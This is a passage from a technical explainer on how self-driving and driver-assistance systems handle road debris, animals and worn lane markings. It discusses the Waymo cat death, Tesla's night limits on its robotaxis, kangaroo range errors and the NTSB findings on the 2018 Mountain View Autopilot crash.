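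Drivers did best when they only needed to brake, responding correctly in 87% of those cases. In 15 events with animals or debris, the safest response was to do nothing, but no driver did that. In one of them, a driver on a motorway at night steered left to avoid a shredded tyre and nearly hit a car in the next lane. Li and colleagues judged that driving over it without sudden steering or braking would have been less risky.

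The study defines a near-crash as an event in which somebody made a rapid evasive manoeuvre, so a driver who calmly drove over a scrap of tyre would not normally appear in the data. This makes the result less damning than it looks. Still, it suggests that software could improve on human reflexes if it could measure the object's height reliably.

Earlier detection would help both people and software. Across all object types, each extra second of reaction time reduced the odds of a crash, rather than a near-crash, by about 45%. The researchers could first identify an object in the camera recordings at about 20 m on average, which left 1.1 seconds for animals and debris. The cameras date from the early 2010s, so newer ones should show objects clearly from farther away.

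### What developers do about it

Developers need many examples of rare objects, and companies with large fleets can search their recordings for them, for instance by looking for sudden swerves. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety cites a 2019 study that detected swerves very accurately from data that connected cars share. The same data could also be used to warn other drivers of debris. However, a search for swerves would miss objects that drivers ran over without reacting, and a network needs those examples to learn what is safe to drive over.

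Notebookcheck's *Tesla reveals how it trains FSD for edge cases* reproduces a list, published by Tesla in 2025, of 16 unusual scenarios that the company uses to train FSD. Two of them involve objects on the road. In one, the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals a traffic cone, and the other is "Dynamic debris (dropped cone)". Cones are among the easiest objects to detect. In the Virginia Tech recordings, cones and construction barrels were generally identifiable from farther away than any other common object, because of their bright colours and reflective surfaces. A network that detects cones well may still miss a grey ramp on grey concrete.

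Version 14 of FSD followed in October 2025, shortly after Demaree's collision. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 release notes* (2025) lists "improved offsetting for road debris", which means moving sideways to pass objects such as tyres, tree branches and boxes. Tesla gave no figures for the improvement. The cases of the log and the fallen tree show that the improvement did not carry over reliably to the Lite version, but they are weak evidence about the full version on newer computers.

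*Detecting and avoiding a ladder in the road*, by the self-driving lorry company Aurora, shows its system detecting a ladder from more than 150 m away and steering around it. According to FreightWaves' *When the rubber meets the road, how will autonomous trucks handle blowouts?*, Aurora's newer cameras detect debris at twice the distance of its first system, and the software of its competitor Kodiak decides whether to swerve, stop or hit an object. Like the log failure that went viral, Aurora's success with the ladder is a single case, and the company chose to publish it.

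Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) describes how David Moss travelled more than 2,700 miles from California to South Carolina in a Model 3 without intervening. The trip shows that FSD can cross the country, but it is very little evidence of how the system handles debris. Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year, with about one police-reported debris crash for every 60 million miles. Most debris encounters are never reported to the police, but a car could still easily cross the country without having to deal with a ladder or a steel ramp. To compare FSD with human drivers, Tesla would have to publish how often its cars meet debris and what they do each time.

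## Animals on the road

Unlike a fallen ladder, an animal may run into the road, stop there or turn back, so a driving system has to detect it and predict its movement. The possible harm depends mostly on the animal's size. Hitting a cat usually kills the cat and hurts nobody in the car, while hitting a deer or a moose can kill the people inside.

### The cat under the stationary taxi

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi ran over KitKat, a cat that lived in a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco. The car had stopped to pick up passengers. Three days later Waymo said that the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

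Video from the shop's security camera contradicts this. Mission Local (2025) reports that KitKat was under the taxi, near the front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before it drove off. Witnesses had seen him sit in front of the taxi for five to eight seconds before that. In The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), passer-by Meg Brigman describes crouching at the front of the taxi and trying to lure him out, but he retreated towards the back. Brigman moved away, the taxi set off almost immediately, and a rear tyre hit him.

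Waymo told The New York Times that it had left Brigman out of its first statement because it did not want to suggest she was to blame. That doesn't explain why the company said the cat had darted under a moving car. Waymo also confirmed that its cars have no sensors underneath. Experts told Mission Local (2025) that such sensors would soon get dirty and stop working.

The car may not have needed one. Missy Cummings, the robotics professor whose group ran the traffic-cone trials described earlier, thinks it almost certainly detected KitKat while he was in front of it. In her view, it lacked object permanence, the understanding that something hidden still exists. Her claim that self-driving cars have no memory is too strong if taken literally, because tracking software stores an object's earlier positions and can bridge short gaps. But a tracker normally deletes an object it hasn't measured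 for a while, so that its list doesn't fill up with things that are long gone. A cat hidden for 25 seconds could easily be dropped from the list.

Waymo says it designs its cars to have no blind spots around them, so their sensors should be able to cover every way out from underneath. If an animal went under the car and the sensors did not detect it leaving, software could assume it was still there, without needing a sensor under the car. This assumption would sometimes be wrong, because the sensors might miss a cat as it left, and the taxi would then wait for an animal that had gone.

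Moving off slowly would reduce the cost of such mistakes. The rear wheels of a car this size are about 3 m behind the front wheels. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it covers its first 3 m in

t = √(2 × 3 m / 2 m/s²) = 1.7 s

At a steady 0.5 m/s it would take 6 s, which gives a cat much more time to get clear.

Brigman's behaviour was another clue, but the software seems to have treated her only as something to avoid hitting. According to Waymo, the car pulled away once she had moved out of its path. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in automotive technology, told the newspaper that Waymo's cars can interpret a police officer's hand signals, but that this one probably couldn't recognise that a person looking under a car might signal a problem. Brigman believes a human driver would have stopped and asked. She had no quick way to warn the car or the company. The official procedure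 for people outside a Waymo is to scan a QR code that leads to a page of contact details.

The space under a car can also hide a person. In 2023 a driverless taxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, failed to detect a woman pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet (6 m). Cummings therefore calls KitKat's death entirely foreseeable.

### Two dogs and a duck

At about 8 p.m. on 30 November 2025, another Waymo hit a small, unleashed dog in San Francisco, and the dog's family later had it put down. According to Slashdot, a person who claimed to be a passenger wrote that the dog weighed 20 to 30 pounds (9 to 14 kg) and that children in the car had seen the collision. Waymo said only that its vehicle had "made contact" with the dog in the road, which doesn't show whether the car detected the dog late, predicted its path wrongly or had no time to stop.

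Waymo was more specific about a dog that one of its cars killed in May 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a 'small dog'*). The company said the system correctly identified the dog but could not avoid it. This is plausible if a dog runs out from behind a parked car. A dog running at 5 m/s crosses a 2 m gap in 0.4 s, less than the half second assumed in the earlier examples before the brakes take effect. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 9 m to stop. Better recognition would not help in such a case, and the car would have to slow down in advance wherever parked vehicles could hide an animal or a child.

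Scott Moura, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, told Mission Local that predicting how an animal will react to the car is itself a problem. Pedestrians and drivers signal to each other, for instance by slowing down or making eye contact, but a frightened cat may run towards the wheels.

In April 2026, residents of Austin, Texas, reported that a test car from the self-driving company Avride had killed a duck near her nest by a park lake. A person was in the driver's seat. *Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a witness who said that the car neither slowed down nor stopped afterwards. The witness also said that the car drove through a stop sign, which Avride denied, citing the car's data.

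Avride did not explain why the car failed to brake. A duck 30 cm tall would be large enough to detect in good light. At 40 km/h a car needs about 14 m to stop, and at that distance the duck would be roughly 40 pixels high in an image from the camera used for the debris examples. The software may have failed to recognise the duck, or recognised her and predicted that she would move. The person in the driver's seat apparently did not brake either.

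Avride kept its cars off the roads around the lake while it investigated. This protected the ducks there but did not improve the system, and it worked only because the company knew where the ducks lived.

### Why Tesla's taxis stop at 11 p.m.

Tesla restricts the hours of Robotaxi, its driverless taxi service in Austin, rather than the streets. The service opened in June 2025 and ran from 6 a.m. to midnight. Tesla later moved the closing time to 10 p.m., then to 11 p.m. at the start of October 2026. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote that the main problem Tesla was trying to solve was running over pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".

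A camera separates a kitten from the road by the difference in brightness. Light arrives as individual photons, and the number that reaches a sensor varies randomly by about its own square root. If the part of the image covered by the kitten would collect N photons from bare road, and the kitten is brighter or darker by a fraction C, the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = C·N / √N = C·√N

With a contrast of 10% and 10,000 photons, the ratio is 10 and the kitten stands out. With a hundredth of the light, the ratio is 1, so the kitten differs from the road by no more than the random variation. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs a moving scene.

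Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that Musk says cameras see very well in the dark "when the AI is doing the photon count". But even photon counting can't remove the randomness of the light itself. Combining four images would double the signal-to-noise ratio, but would take some time.

Getting closer helps more. Where headlights provide most of the light, the illumination on the kitten and the area of its image each fall with the square of the distance, so N falls with the fourth power and the signal-to-noise ratio with the square. A kitten that is invisible at 20 m may be obvious at 8 m, but by then the car has little room to stop.

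If a camera reliably detected a kitten at 25 m by day and at 8 m on a dark street, a car with the usual reaction time and braking could stop for it from about 56 km/h by day but from only 28 km/h at night. At night, the car's operator can make it drive very slowly, accept that it will hit some animals, or keep it off the road. A maker of a driver-assistance system can leave the problem to the driver, as Tesla does in its manuals. The Austin taxis had no safety monitor on board by August 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*), so Tesla has to handle the problem through their operational design domain, which includes the hours of service.

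The closing time is a crude limit, though, because it reduces night driving without ruling out the conditions Musk described. In early October the sun sets in Austin soon after 7 p.m., so the taxis still drive in the dark for nearly four hours. An 11 p.m. limit would have kept a car off the street when KitKat died, but not when the Waymo hit the dog at about 8 p.m. A rule based on measured light, or on which streets have good lamps, would address the problem better, but passengers would find it harder to plan around.

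Lidar doesn't depend on daylight, and Waymo's lidar-equipped taxis run around the clock. If the beams are 0.1° apart vertically, about four would hit a kitten 15 cm tall at 20 m. Lidar can't help with an animal under the car, as KitKat's death shows.

Musk soon said that Tesla had solved the problem. On 12 October, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash* (Price, 2026) reported that he was promoting an update to detect animals in difficult conditions at night. He gave no release date or performance data, according to Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026). Useful data would include the distance at which the cars detect a small, dark animal on an unlit street and how often they brake for a shadow or a seam of tar.

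### Counting the animals

In the same interview, Musk said that Waymo's cars "run over a lot of pets". According to Ghanamma, US crash reports for July 2025 to July 2026 contain at least nine Waymo collisions with animals, six of which the company described as involving domestic animals. Tesla reported one, with a supervised robotaxi. 凤凰网's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026) probably describes the same collision, in which a dog ran in front of a Model Y in Austin in September 2025 and then ran off, apparently unhurt.

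These numbers don't support Musk's comparison. Popa puts Waymo's fleet at roughly 4,000 driverless cars and Tesla's in Austin at about 17. Tesla's service also closes for part of the night. A single collision is consistent with a true average from well under one to more than five a year, so Tesla's rate per mile could be lower than Waymo's or much higher.

After the dog's death in 2025, Waymo defended its record by saying that its cars have far fewer injury-causing collisions than human drivers. That matters for people's safety, but it doesn't show whether the cars hit fewer pets. Mission Local estimates that human drivers in the United States probably hit more than a million animals a year. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so a million collisions would be one every 3 million miles. Many of those collisions are with deer on country roads, where Waymo has little service, so a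 fair comparison would need the rate at which human drivers hit cats and dogs on the same city streets that Waymo's cars use.

The reports are also incomplete. A cat weighs about 4 kg and a taxi more than two tonnes, so hitting a cat barely changes the taxi's speed. Cummings asked whether the car that hit KitKat had detected the collision and alerted a remote employee. If a car doesn't detect a collision, its maker may learn of it only when a bystander complains.

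The gap is larger for privately owned Level 2 cars. NHTSA's standing order requires makers to report a crash involving one of these cars only if it is serious, for example if somebody dies or goes to hospital, or if an airbag deploys. If a car with FSD on hits a deer and loses a headlight, the driver may tell an insurer, but the crash need not appear in the federal data. Dashcam recordings are often the only public evidence of such crashes, and like recordings of debris, they are biased towards dramatic cases.

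### Deer, moose and kangaroos

Human drivers often hit large animals. The insurer State Farm estimates well over a million claims for animal collisions in the United States each year, most for deer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, counts roughly 200 deaths a year in collisions with animals, compared with the AAA Foundation's estimate of 72 for debris. A moose is especially dangerous because the front of a car knocks its long legs away and its body, which can weigh several hundred kilograms, lands on the windscreen.

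Braking helps even when the car can't stop in time. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² for one second before the impact slows from 90 to 65 km/h and loses almost half its kinetic energy. A system that detects a deer late can still save lives if its maker allows it to brake hard when a collision is unavoidable, which Uber's test car in Tempe could not do.

A 2024 dashcam recording shows a Tesla Model 3 hitting a deer that was standing in the middle of the road at night. The car did not brake or swerve, and its owner said FSD was on. Sayan Mitra, the engineer quoted earlier on debris, told Popular Science that the software may not have detected the deer reliably, because a grey animal on grey pavement, in line with the road markings, has few features a camera can pick out. Mitra and William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, also thought Tesla might not have trained its network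 on enough images of deer from that angle. Training on more deer images would fill such a gap but would not make a dark camera image brighter.

Volvo developed a function to detect large animals and added it to its automatic emergency braking in the mid-2010s. A camera and a radar scan the road ahead, and software compares what they detect with the outlines and movements of animals such as moose, deer and horses. If it predicts a collision, the car warns the driver and then brakes. Volvo says in its manuals that the function works best when it has a clear side view of an animal moving normally. It may miss an animal that is running, partly hidden, facing the car or hard to distinguish from its background, so it could miss a deer running out of a wood at dusk. It does not cover cats and dogs.

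In 2017 David Pickett, Volvo's technical manager in Australia, told the broadcaster ABC that hopping kangaroos caused errors in the distance estimates of Volvo's detection system, which used the ground as a reference. A kangaroo in mid-hop appeared farther away than it was, then closer when it landed.

Simple geometry shows why. On a flat road, a camera at height h sees the feet of an animal at distance Z a certain number of pixels below the horizon:

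y = f·h / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. Software can reverse this to get Z = f·h / y, as long as the feet are on the ground. If the animal is at height u above the road, its feet appear higher in the image and the estimate becomes

Z_est = Z·h / (h − u)

To a camera 1.4 m above the road, a kangaroo 40 m away and half a metre in the air appears to be 62 m away. It lands about 0.3 s later, when a car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) is 32 m from it and the estimate is correct again. The kangaroo therefore seems to have come 30 m closer, which implies a closing speed of more than 90 m/s. Tracking software may reject the new measurement as an error or treat it as a second animal.

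The camera detects the kangaroo throughout, and the software may classify it correctly, but it misjudges the animal's position. Scholtes and Eckstein would call this an error of state. Radar and lidar can measure the kangaroo's distance even when its feet are off the road, so a system that gave their readings priority would avoid the error. A camera-only system could compare the animal's size over several images or be trained on recordings of hopping kangaroos.

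Engineers can test for this on a track by pulling a full-size model across the road, as testers in China have done with a model wild boar. A model that slides on a platform would not reveal the kangaroo problem, because it does not hop. A single trial at one speed would also show little about how a car responds to a deer that stops halfway across. A useful test would vary the lighting and the model's direction and gait, and record whether the car hit the model and how far away it was when it first reacted.

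### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so it needs no headlights. The radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. If an animal's coat is at 20 °C and the road at 0 °C, the animal gives off about

(293 K / 273 K)⁴ − 1 = 33%

more than the road, if both surfaces radiate equally well. Its colour makes no difference, which makes this sensor well suited to a grey kitten on grey tarmac.

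The advantage shrinks in warm weather. If the road is also at 20 °C, the animal and the road look alike to a thermal camera, and tarmac in a Texan summer can stay warm long after dark. Thick fur also insulates an animal, so its surface may be only slightly warmer than the air. A thermal camera doesn't measure distance or detect lane markings. Ordinary glass blocks the wavelengths it uses, so it can't be mounted behind the windscreen with the other cameras.

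BMW, Audi and Mercedes-Benz have offered night-vision systems with thermal cameras that highlight people and large animals on a display, giving drivers more time to react on unlit roads. In a driverless car, the braking software would have to use the thermal image and also determine the distance to the warm object, for example from lidar.

### Braking for a small animal

Hitting a deer can injure the people in the car, which is a strong reason to brake. Braking hard for a cat or a duck protects the animal but may endanger people in the vehicle behind. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving concluded in 2017 that developers must program cars to accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. German traffic law forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason when another vehicle is following, and courts have often held that a small animal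 isn't one.

This priority seems right, but it settles fewer cases than it might appear to. When two vehicles brake equally hard, the one behind stops in time if its gap in seconds is longer than its driver's reaction time. A self-driving car can measure that gap with its rear sensors. If the road behind is clear or the gap is three seconds, the car can brake fully for a cat at little risk to anyone else. If a lorry is one second behind, the car should probably slow only gently. Human drivers seldom have time to check the mirror before braking, so software could make this choice better than they do.

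An automated car can respond to an animal only if it recognises it early and with reasonable confidence. Riggs told Popular Science that such cars don't make ethical decisions and choose the path most likely to avoid a collision. But somebody at the company has to decide how to weigh hitting a cat against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a rear-end crash, even if the software stores that decision as a number. Mitra sees an urgent need for companies to be open about such objectives.

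A driver in Britain who injures a dog, a horse, a sheep or certain other farm animals must stop and give their details, but the rule does not cover cats or ducks. To follow such a rule, a driverless car would have to notice the impact and recognise what it had hit.

In KitKat's case, the taxi was standing still, and waiting a little longer to protect the animal would have put nobody at risk.

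## Lane lines followed into a barrier (Mountain View, 2018)

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X steered out of its lane on a motorway in Mountain View, California, and hit a damaged crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier. Tesla's Autopilot was controlling the steering and speed. The driver, Walter Huang, died in hospital that afternoon. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), which includes a second-by-second record from the car.

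### The triangle between the lanes

Huang was driving south on US Highway 101 in the second lane from the left. The leftmost lane splits off there towards another motorway, State Route 85. A paved triangle called a gore, which vehicles are not supposed to enter, separates the two lanes. It starts where one solid white line divides into two and runs for 630 feet (192 m) to the barrier, where it is 17.5 feet (5.3 m) wide. A crash attenuator, which telescopes to slow a car gradually, stood in front of the barrier.

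The right-hand line of the gore was also the left-hand line of Huang's lane. NTSB investigators found this line worn and faded along the first half of the gore, while the gore's left-hand line was easier to see. The triangle had no stripes inside it to mark it as closed to traffic.

### The last ten seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Distance to attenuator (m) | Distance to vehicle ahead (m) | Steering wheel angle |
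|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 106 | 286 | 26 | 1.3° left |
| 6.9 | 103 | 199 | 26 | 1.6° left |
| 5.9 | 103 | 171 | 25 | 5.6° left |
| 4.9 | 102 | 142 | 25 | 0.8° left |
| 3.9 | 100 | 114 | None detected | 0.3° right |
| 2.9 | 100 | 86 | None detected | 1.1° right |
| 1.9 | 105 | 58 | None detected | 1.0° right |
| 0.9 | 110 | 28 | None detected | 3.8° left |
| 0 | 114 | 0 | Not recorded | Not recorded |

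Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, turned left towards the gore about 5.9 seconds and 560 feet before the attenuator. Two seconds later the car was fully inside the gore. The vehicle it had been following stayed in the correct lane, so the cruise control no longer detected anything ahead and began to accelerate towards its set speed of 75 mph (121 km/h).

The car hit the attenuator at about 71 mph (114 km/h). It gave no collision warning, its automatic emergency braking did not activate, and Huang neither braked nor steered away. For some time after it left its lane, the car still had enough room to stop. At 2.9 s before impact, it was 86 m from the attenuator and needed about 69 m to stop, assuming the same reaction time and braking as in earlier examples. Instead it sped up, increasing its kinetic energy by about 30%.

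### How a car follows two lines

A simple lane-following controller repeats the same few steps many times a second. The software first finds the pixels that look like lane markings and converts them into positions on the road. It then fits a curve to the line on each side:

y(x) = c₀ + c₁·x + c₂·x²

where x is the distance ahead and y the distance to the left of the car. The value c₀ gives the line's present distance from the car, c₁ its direction and c₂ its bend. The average of the two curves is the middle of the lane:

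y_mid(x) = (y_left(x) + y_right(x)) / 2

The controller picks a point on this middle line, perhaps 40 m ahead, and steers along an arc that leads to it. For a point at distance L, the curvature of the arc (one divided by its radius) is approximately

κ = 2·y_mid(L) / L²

In a straight lane 3.6 m wide, the lines are 1.8 m to the left and right of a centred car. These offsets average to zero, so the car drives straight.

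Suppose the software loses the worn left line and instead uses the clearer line on the far side of the gore. If the gore widened evenly, it was about 1.7 m wide 40 m ahead of where Huang's car began to swerve. The software's lane would be 1.7 m too wide there, and its middle would be 0.85 m too far left. At the car's speed, the formula gives a sideways acceleration of about 0.9 m/s², compared with the roughly 1.2 m/s² the car recorded. Tesla's controller is certainly more complicated and the 40 m is an assumption, but one wrong line could produce a swerve of roughly this size.

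Software usually guards against such mistakes by rejecting a detected line that suddenly jumps sideways from its position a moment earlier. This check is weak at a fork because both edges of the gore begin at the same point, so the software can switch from one to the other without a jump.

By 3.9 s before impact, the software had probably begun to treat the two edges of the gore as the two sides of a lane. The gore was then about 2.2 m wide, hardly wider than the car, and its edges were the nearest lines on either side of the car. The car was roughly in the middle of the gore, about 2.9 m to the left of the middle of Huang's lane. If only the left line had been wrong, the controller would have aimed only 1.1 m to the left of the middle. The car held an almost straight course between the edges of the gore for the next two seconds.

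The NTSB attributes the swerve to limitations in the vision software but states that the exact reason is unknown. Tesla's engineers told the agency that Autosteer had probably lost its prediction of the lane for a moment, identified a stronger line on the left side of the gore, or both. The sun was also shining towards the camera from slightly left of straight ahead. Investigators who drove the route a few days later found the glare minor and could see the lines, but they could not determine how the glare affected the camera.

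The NTSB reviewed 15 days of recordings from Huang's car and found two similar earlier swerves, on 27 February and 19 March, apparently near the same gore. The recordings had no GPS positions, so investigators inferred the location from his daily routine. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. On 19 March he wrote to a friend that Autopilot had almost made him hit the median again. A random camera error would be unlikely to recur at the same spot, so the layout and markings probably played a large part.

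Nine days before the crash, Tesla released an update meant to improve the recognition of faded markings. It tried 13 times to send the update to Huang's car, but the connection was too poor. The NTSB does not know whether Tesla's later changes to lane detection would have prevented the crash.

A driver in New Jersey described a similar error in February 2019. According to Good Morning America, Eric Carter told police that he had meant to go straight at a junction when his Model X pulled right, left the road and struck a kerb. He thought the car had mistaken a turning lane for its own. Digital Trends' *Model X owner claims confused Autopilot causes crash; Tesla rejects blame* reports that Tesla rejected the blame, so this case rests on the driver's account.

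### Why the car did not brake

The car's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking combined radar and camera data to detect slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. The NTSB concluded that the system was not designed to detect crash attenuators and did not detect this one. US regulators did not require it to detect them, and NHTSA tested such systems only with vehicle-shaped targets and at speeds of up to 45 mph (72 km/h).

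The sensors may still have picked up the attenuator. It was a large structure in clear weather, and its metal parts may well have returned a radar echo. But radar software often discounts echoes from stationary objects, as described earlier, and this one did not come from a vehicle that the camera software could confirm. The crash data do not show whether the sensors missed the attenuator or the software discounted it.

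The cruise control made matters worse by accelerating when it detected no vehicle ahead. Two months earlier, in Culver City, California, a Tesla on Autopilot was following a car that changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. The Tesla accelerated and hit the fire engine at 31 mph (50 km/h). Its collision warning sounded about half a second before impact, and its emergency braking did not activate. Requiring the system to confirm that the road ahead was clear before accelerating would have helped in both crashes, although it would sometimes delay acceleration unnecessarily.

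### The driver, the attenuator and the probable cause

Autopilot monitored Huang's attention by measuring the force of his hands on the steering wheel. It had warned him earlier in the trip but gave no warning in the last 15 minutes before the crash, although his hands were off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds. The system could then allow three minutes without hands when following another car on a motorway. It detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash.

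A strategy game was open on Huang's phone, and the phone's data use was consistent with him playing it. The NTSB could not establish whether he was holding the phone, but considered the game the likely distraction. He knew about the fault and had corrected it twice, which shows that an attentive driver could catch it, but knowing about a fault does little to help a driver who isn't watching when it recurs.

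On 12 March, a Toyota Prius had hit the attenuator at more than 75 mph (121 km/h) and crushed it, though the Prius's driver survived. The California Highway Patrol did not report the damage to the state's transport department, Caltrans, whose workers found it eight days later. They put out cones and a plastic barricade, and replaced the attenuator three days after Huang's death. The NTSB concluded from crash tests and the Prius's data that Huang would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

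Drivers had damaged this attenuator at least 12 times since 2006, and Caltrans had repaired it more than twice as often as any other attenuator at a left-hand exit in the district. Most cars of that period had no automatic steering, so human drivers evidently misread the junction too.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore because of system limitations, and Huang's failure to respond. It concluded that he didn't respond because he was distracted, probably by the phone game, and relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring contributed to the crash by making it easier for him to become complacent and inattentive. The damaged attenuator made his injuries more severe, and the agency blames its condition on the Highway Patrol's failure to report the damage and on systemic delays in Caltrans's repairs.

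Before drivers could enable Autosteer, the car's display warned them not to use it where lane markings were absent, faded or ambiguous. But they could then switch it on wherever the car detected lines. Tesla told the NTSB that limits on where a system may operate don't apply at Level 2, because the driver decides where to use it. The agency replied that drivers can be expected to misuse such a system. The agency's argument is stronger for worn markings, because a driver can't easily tell when a line is too faint for the camera.

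### Finding the physical edge

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* that detecting lane lines, detecting kerbs and working out the drivable space are separate tasks. Cameras find a road edge well if it contrasts with its surroundings. Lidar gives more direct evidence of edges that rise above the road, even if they have little or no paint.

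A kerb is typically about 10 cm high. A lidar method can look for one by comparing the highest and lowest points in each small area, but it has to look for a sudden step because many roads slope gently to the side for drainage. A 2% slope changes the height by 7 cm across one lane, nearly as much as a kerb does.

Palos and García (2026), in *GHySSeg*, combine the step in height with a change in distance. A lidar beam that points slightly downwards hits flat road at a distance r. If the surface is higher by H, the beam hits it sooner, at

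r′ = r·(1 − H/h)

where h is the height of the sensor. For a sensor 2 m up, a 10 cm kerb shortens a distance of 30 m to 28.5 m. A small step in height therefore produces a jump of 1.5 m in distance, and the line of points on the road bends back towards the car where the kerb begins. The program follows each line of points outwards from the car's own centreline until it reaches such a boundary. It needs no training, so engineers can trace each of its errors to a particular measurement.

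Distant kerbs are hard to detect because few lidar points land on them. A spinning lidar draws rings on the road, and each ring crosses a kerb only once on each side. If neighbouring beams are 0.4° apart and the sensor is 2 m up, the rings are about 3 m apart at a distance of 30 m and about 13 m apart at 60 m. A short traffic island could lie between two rings. *Annotation-Free Detection of Drivable Areas and Curbs Leveraging LiDAR Point Cloud Maps* (2026) deals with this by discarding all points more than 30 m ahead before looking for kerbs. If an edge lies across the car's path, 30 m is enough to stop only from about 62 km/h or less.

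Palos and García use a newer type of lidar, now appearing in production cars, that concentrates its points in front of the vehicle and can resolve kerbs much farther away. In a test on 100 hand-labelled scans, 90.7% of the points marked as road by either their method or the labels were marked by both. Their method took about 22 milliseconds per scan. Because the 90.7% figure covers the whole road surface, it can hide errors at the edge, where only a few of the points lie.

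Another approach is to find the road and take its limits as the edges. *PRISM-Loc* (2025) fits a flat plane to the ground and treats the plane's borders as kerbs. It gives more weight to points near the middle of the road so that raised pavements don't distort the plane. A single plane fits less well where the road has a strong camber or changes slope.

Lidar methods of this kind rely on a rise in height, so they may have nothing to detect where a road ends in level grass. A camera can do better here because grass and tarmac look different. A segmentation network labels each pixel as drivable or not, and the software searches up each column of the image from the car to the first pixel that isn't road. On flat ground, it can calculate the distance to the edge from how far that pixel is below the horizon, using the same geometry as in the kangaroo example. The method can mistake a dark shadow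 for an edge, or a grey concrete wall for more road.

A stored map can also supply the edge, but only if the car locates itself precisely. A 1 m error in the car's position shifts every mapped edge by 1 m, enough to make a barrier appear in a clear lane. A map can also lack an edge, a problem that later affected Waymo.

### When paint and edge disagree

If two sensors measure the same edge, software can average the results and give more weight to the more accurate one. Averaging fails when the measurements are of different things. If one possible lane boundary is 1.8 m to the left and another is 4 m to the left, the average is 2.9 m, where there is no boundary. The software has to keep both candidates and look for evidence that one of them is wrong.

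Such evidence existed at Mountain View. The gore was only about 0.6 m wide beside the car when the swerve began, far too narrow for a lane. The vehicle ahead stayed in the correct lane, and the Tesla was still tracking it one second into the swerve. Autosteer was designed to use both lane markings and the vehicle ahead, so the software either gave too little weight to the vehicle ahead or misidentified that vehicle's lane. A vehicle ahead isn't always a safe guide, because it may be taking the exit.

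Another solution is to give paint and physical edges different roles when planning the path. The planner can choose the path with the lowest cost

J = a·(distance from lane centre)² + b·(curvature)²

added up along the path, and consider only paths that stay at least, say, half a metre from every hard edge. The numbers a and b set how strongly the planner prefers the middle of the lane and smooth steering. A painted line then influences the path but can never justify driving into a wall. If no path satisfies the condition, the car brakes.

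This arrangement reflects the difference in harm between crossing a line into an empty lane, which usually does no damage, and hitting a concrete barrier at motorway speed, which can kill the driver. However, it also makes the car react as strongly to a false edge as to a real one. If the software mistakes a seam of tar for a kerb, the car may brake hard or swerve out of a safe lane. Designers can require confirmation before the software treats an edge as hard, but, as with other hazards, the car keeps getting closer in the meantime.

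Detecting physical edges would not have kept Huang's car in its lane, because the gore was paved and drivable until the last few metres. A drivable-space network would have been right to label it as road surface. To stay out of it, the car had to interpret the markings. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction between where a vehicle can physically go and what the markings allow. Detecting the physical edge could still have served as a backup, and at 114 m the car had room to respond to it.

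Caltrans painted chevrons in the gore four months after the crash. Tesla told the NTSB that the markings would have made no difference to the software in Huang's car but might help later versions distinguish a gore from a lane.

### Tesla's "Drivable Space" warning

In June 2018 Tesla added a function that responds to certain unknown objects in the car's path. According to the NTSB, it uses the cameras, without radar, to set a boundary where the drivable space ahead ends. When the car approaches that boundary, a chime sounds and the car brakes as hard as it can. Drivers cannot switch the function off while Autopilot is active. The earlier system reacted mainly to vehicles, but the new function does not need to recognise a barrier as a particular kind of object.

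The warning comes at most 2.5 s before the predicted collision. With a reaction time t and braking a, a car that starts to react T seconds before a collision can stop in time if its speed is no higher than

v = 2a·(T − t)

With the usual 7 m/s² and 0.5 s, this gives 28 m/s, or about 101 km/h. Huang's car was travelling at about that speed 2.5 s before impact, so in the best case the function might have stopped it or left only a minor collision. From his set speed of 121 km/h, the car would still have hit the barrier at about 49 km/h. These figures fit Tesla's description of the function as mainly a way to warn drivers and make impacts less severe.

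The function works only if the cameras detect the boundary in time. In glare or fog, loss of contrast can hide both a lane line and the barrier behind it. The function also doesn't warn the driver earlier that the car has left its lane. Tesla addressed that in the same update with a separate, immediate alert if the system detects an unusual lane line while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

### The New Jersey median crossing and other road departures

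At about 8:30 a.m. on 22 August 2026, a Tesla travelling south on Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, ran off the left side of the road into the grass median. It hit a tree, slid into the northbound lanes and struck an SUV, killing the SUV's driver, Phillip Eastman, 68. 6abc's *1 dead, 2 others injured following crash on Route 55* (2026) reported that, according to police, the Tesla's driver had lost control.

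In October, Lambert (2026) matched the crash to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA (*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Tesla lists the car as a 2021 Model Y and its driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". It withheld other parts of the record from the public.

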